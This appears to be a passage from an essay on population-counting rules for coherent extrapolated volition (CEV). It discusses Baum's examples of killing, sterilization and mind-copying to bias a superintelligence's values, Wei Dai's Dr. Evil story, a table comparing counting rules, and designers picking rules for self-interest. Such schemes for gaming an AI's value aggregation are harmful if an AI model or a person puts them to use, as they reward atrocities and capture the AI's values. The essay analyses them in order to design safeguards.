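Baum also considers killings that somebody might commit to influence an AI, a motive nobody had for killing the Moriori or the Nahua.

### Killing for influence

In his simplest example, someone wants an AI to follow one ethical theory and kills everybody who supports a different one. The AI consults the survivors, finds that they agree on that theory, and follows it.

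In his other example, one country spends its money on AI research and another spends it on weapons. The first country is about to finish an advanced AI, and its designers plan to count every living human. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the attackers' values. The attackers benefit only because the designers were fair. If the designers had counted just their own citizens, the attackers could have left the AI with nobody to count, but they couldn't have made it serve them.

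Baum thinks laws against murder may limit killing meant to bias an AI, and that states may be unwilling to kill for that reason alone. He sees superintelligence as a possible exception because so much would be at stake. He also worries that attackers would miscalculate. Governments planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered that it could cause a nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too.

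An example with only two countries exaggerates the reward, though. If a country with 5 percent of humanity wiped out another of the same size, its share would rise only to 5.3 percent, because everyone else's share would rise too. To reach half, it would have to kill about 95 percent of all other people. The arithmetic in this section is not taken from a source. A state that could kill that many people could probably seize the AI instead. Counting the living is therefore more likely to add a motive to a war that already has other motives than to cause a war by itself.

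Some rules reward an attack much less than others. Suppose 60 people live in the country that builds the AI and 40 in the country that attacks it. The table shows the attackers' share of all influence after the attack.

| Rule | No attack | 30 killed | 59 killed | All 60 killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count whoever is alive | 40% | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Split a third equally between surviving countries, the rest by headcount | 43% | 55% | 82% | 100% |
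| Give survivors the shares of their dead | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Count everyone alive before the attack | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Giving survivors the votes of their dead applies reweighting to future massacres. It removes the reward for killing part of a people, but not for killing all of them. It also lets attackers choose who inherits the votes. If they kill 59 people in a group of 60 and spare one collaborator who shares their values, he casts all 60 votes for what the attackers want.

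The Khmer Rouge caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths in Cambodia in the 1970s, out of a population of about 8 million. A correction that restored Cambodia's numbers and divided the extra influence among living Cambodians would give former Khmer Rouge members part of their victims' influence.

### Births and copies

Some of Baum's examples stop people from voting without killing them. Members of the Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep black Americans from the polls, and other manipulators tell their rivals the wrong date for an election. Neither method would work against CEV, which doesn't require anyone to vote, but methods that change who exists still would.

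Forced sterilization and policies to raise birth rates are slow ways of doing this. If a country of 100 million people with 1.5 million births a year raised births by a tenth for ten years, it would gain 1.5 million people, or 1.5 percent. The children might grow up to disagree with the government. Sterilization can do more damage to a small people. In the late 1990s, Peru's government sterilized some 270,000 women, many of them Indigenous and many without real consent. The government wasn't trying to influence an AI, but a count of the living would treat the resulting smaller families as if the women had chosen them.

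Copying minds would be much faster. In Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil learns that a rival project will run CEV in a week. He can scan his brain and run it as software, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. He gives each copy a unique experience in case the AI ignores exact duplicates, and compresses the copies to fit his storage. They leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 percent of the weight.

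A reader who posts as Blueberry suggested giving less weight to each additional person who shares a goal. Dr. Evil's wish would count in full, his first copy's wish would count a tenth as much, the next copy's a hundredth, and so on. However many copies he made, he and his copies together could never exceed 10/9 of one person's weight.

This would stop Dr. Evil, but if the AI applied it to everyone, the two groups in the earlier example would get almost equal weight, because all 95 members of A want one thing and all 5 members of B want another. A massacre would barely reduce B's weight unless it killed every member. But 95 people who reached the same view independently would count for hardly more than one, and any group could gain influence by having its members want slightly different things.

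An AI could instead ignore only copies made to cheat. In another reader's counterexample, a scientist who has never heard of CEV splits himself into trillions of copies to test different hypotheses, and CEV starts before he has merged them again. He didn't intend to cheat, but his copies would outnumber everyone else just as Dr. Evil's would.

Whether artificial minds should count at all is a separate question. Baum points out that a single cyber attack might change the values of a whole population of mass-produced minds, and suggests this could be a reason to deny them standing. But if those minds do hold moral values, this would exclude them for being easy to attack.

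### Deterring future killing

A counting rule can remove part of the reward for future killing, but no rule announced now can deter a massacre that has already happened. Cortés couldn't have foreseen such a rule in 1519, so it couldn't have influenced him. Deterrence can therefore justify giving his victims' descendants extra weight only if doing so would deter someone in the future.

Timing also matters for deterring future manipulators. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the AI in Wei Dai's story could commit itself to killing all the copies of anyone who had made a trillion of them, so that nobody who understood its code would have tried it. Wei Dai asked why the AI would adopt that commitment if its values already gave Dr. Evil 99 percent of the weight. Alexander conceded that the commitment would stop later copiers but wouldn't apply retroactively. Designers who want to deter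 an attack must therefore build the rule in beforehand rather than leave it to a second round of CEV, when the attackers would already control the vote.

It is harder to say whether a policy of never rewarding conquest must cover old conquests to be credible. Two other readers debated this. Gunnar_Zarncke proposed that deliberate changes in population size shouldn't count, whether by copying, birth control or murder. Jiro replied that the AI would then have to add the couple of million Carthaginians who might be alive if Rome hadn't destroyed Carthage, and asked why CEV could accept a population reduced by mass murder but not one enlarged by copying.

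Gunnar_Zarncke answered that the Romans weren't trying to influence CEV and that societies eventually forgive old deeds. He compared CEV to a rich ancestor's will. An heir who kills another heir after the ancestor dies usually loses his share, but an heir who killed one before the ancestor died keeps his share unless the will says otherwise.

Both parts of this answer have problems. States go to war for several reasons at once, so a government could truthfully say that it wanted land and still gain influence over the AI. He cites young people's limited knowledge of the Holocaust as evidence that societies forgive, but people can forget a crime without forgiving it. A time limit based on forgetting would also reward killers who burned the archives.

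Neither reader discussed deterrence in detail, but it offers a good argument for Jiro's side. A would-be conqueror can see what happened to earlier conquerors' gains. If each generation accepts all past conquests and forbids only new ones, he can expect the next generation to accept his.

In 1932, the American secretary of state Henry Stimson announced that the United States wouldn't recognize Japan's gains in Manchuria. Japan's delegate later asked the League of Nations whether Americans would accept international control of the Panama Canal Zone. Japan kept Manchuria until 1945.

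The opposing argument is that an attacker cares about the rule that will apply to him. A new criminal law can deter people without punishing anyone for what they did before it passed. The United Nations Charter banned conquest in 1945 without undoing earlier conquests, and states have annexed much less territory by force since then. Nuclear weapons and the difficulty of holding hostile territory may explain much of that decline, but it happened without reopening every old border.

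The second argument seems stronger. A rule's credibility depends mostly on whether anyone can later change its starting date, and designers can keep that date fixed without correcting for conquests as old as Rome's conquest of Carthage. Correcting for old conquests might make the policy look more sincere, but the main reason to do it has to be that someone alive today is owed the correction.

### Counting people as of a fixed date

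Readers of Wei Dai's story also suggested fixing the date of the count. One, Alexandros, worried about "gaming by genocide" and proposed using the date when CEV was introduced. Another considered counting the people alive around 2000, but asked why groups that had grown between 1900 and 2000 should keep their gains when Dr. Evil couldn't keep his.

Neither worked out the consequences. If the AI counted everyone who was alive in May 2004, when Yudkowsky described CEV, later killing, births and copying would have no effect on anyone's share, but any influence a people had already lost would stay lost. The Yazidis whom Islamic State murdered in 2014 would count, but the Tutsi murdered in Rwanda in 1994 would not. If the massacre of Group B had happened before 2004, the group would still have only its 5 shares.

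A future cutoff date would be dangerous. If designers announced in 2027 that they would count the people alive in 2030, anyone planning to kill for influence would have three years to do it. A past date avoids this, but people who expect designers to choose a date may act before the announcement, and others may act afterwards in the hope that later designers will change the date.

Running CEV in secret would also give attackers no time to prepare, though the reader who suggested this said he would distrust any organization that did it. Secrecy would also sacrifice deterrence, since people can't respond to a rule they haven't heard of.

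The 2004 date would also leave out about 3 billion people born since, while counting more than a billion who have died, mostly of ordinary causes. That is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's boundary. Gunnar_Zarncke's comparison with a will suggests a partial remedy, letting children born after the date divide their parents' shares. Governments would then gain nothing by raising birth rates, but an only child would have more influence than someone with five siblings.

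Evidence of what the dead valued would be easier to find than it is for people who died in earlier centuries, but it would still be patchy. An AI might learn a good deal about an office worker in Seoul from her messages and her friends' memories, but almost nothing about a member of an uncontacted tribe. It would have to use living people as proxies for him, which would again let killers influence the result by choosing whom to spare.

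If the population is counted as of a date close to the present, designers could record detailed interviews with a random sample of each population and store copies in several countries. The sample could represent people who were killed later. This would take far less work than recording everyone, though designers would need to interview nearly everyone in very small peoples. The records would have to be anonymous and well guarded, because a list of who holds which values would help killers find their opponents.

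### Who writes the rules

Baum warns that designers could work out which of the ethically defensible rules is likely to give them the result they want, choose it, and defend it in public without mentioning their real reason. He gives the example of American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia, which match their electoral interests, as their positions on Alaska and Hawaii once did.

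Fixing the count at the population of 2004 would reduce Africa's share from more than a sixth to about a seventh and raise Europe's from about 9 percent to 11. A European designer could sincerely argue that the fixed date prevents manipulation and still have chosen it for the extra 2 percentage points.

Correcting for past injustice gives the programmers even more choices. Three definitions of who belongs to a people, three estimates of how many epidemic deaths to blame on colonists, and two starting dates would make 18 combinations. Yudkowsky, whose limit was about three tries, thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to look through even sixteen. If they also had to decide whether to recognize each of ten disputed massacres, they would have 1,024 possible lists of massacres to choose from before estimating any populations.

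Whoever controlled the list would gain influence over the AI, even without belonging to any people on it. They could recognize massacres of likely allies and demand impossible proof from everyone else. Turkish governments lobbied for decades against foreign recognition of the Armenian genocide, and would presumably have tried harder if recognition had given Armenians more say over a superintelligence. The list could also discourage settlements. If accepting compensation removed a people's claim from the list, that people's leaders would have a reason to refuse it and wait for the AI.

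People with no authority over the design might also interfere, and Baum mentions hacking and tricking the designers. A hacker might be able to distort a correction by changing just one population estimate for 1492, whereas adding false voters to a count of the living would require inventing people.

Counting the living has the advantage of giving designers fewer settings to adjust. But designers from large or victorious peoples may prefer that rule because it protects their share, so its simplicity doesn't show that they chose it impartially.

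One safeguard would be to choose at random from a short list of defensible rules. Yudkowsky, who thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, joked about rolling dice to set the AI's random starting numbers. A lottery would stop designers from picking their favourite rule from the list, but they would still decide which rules go on it.
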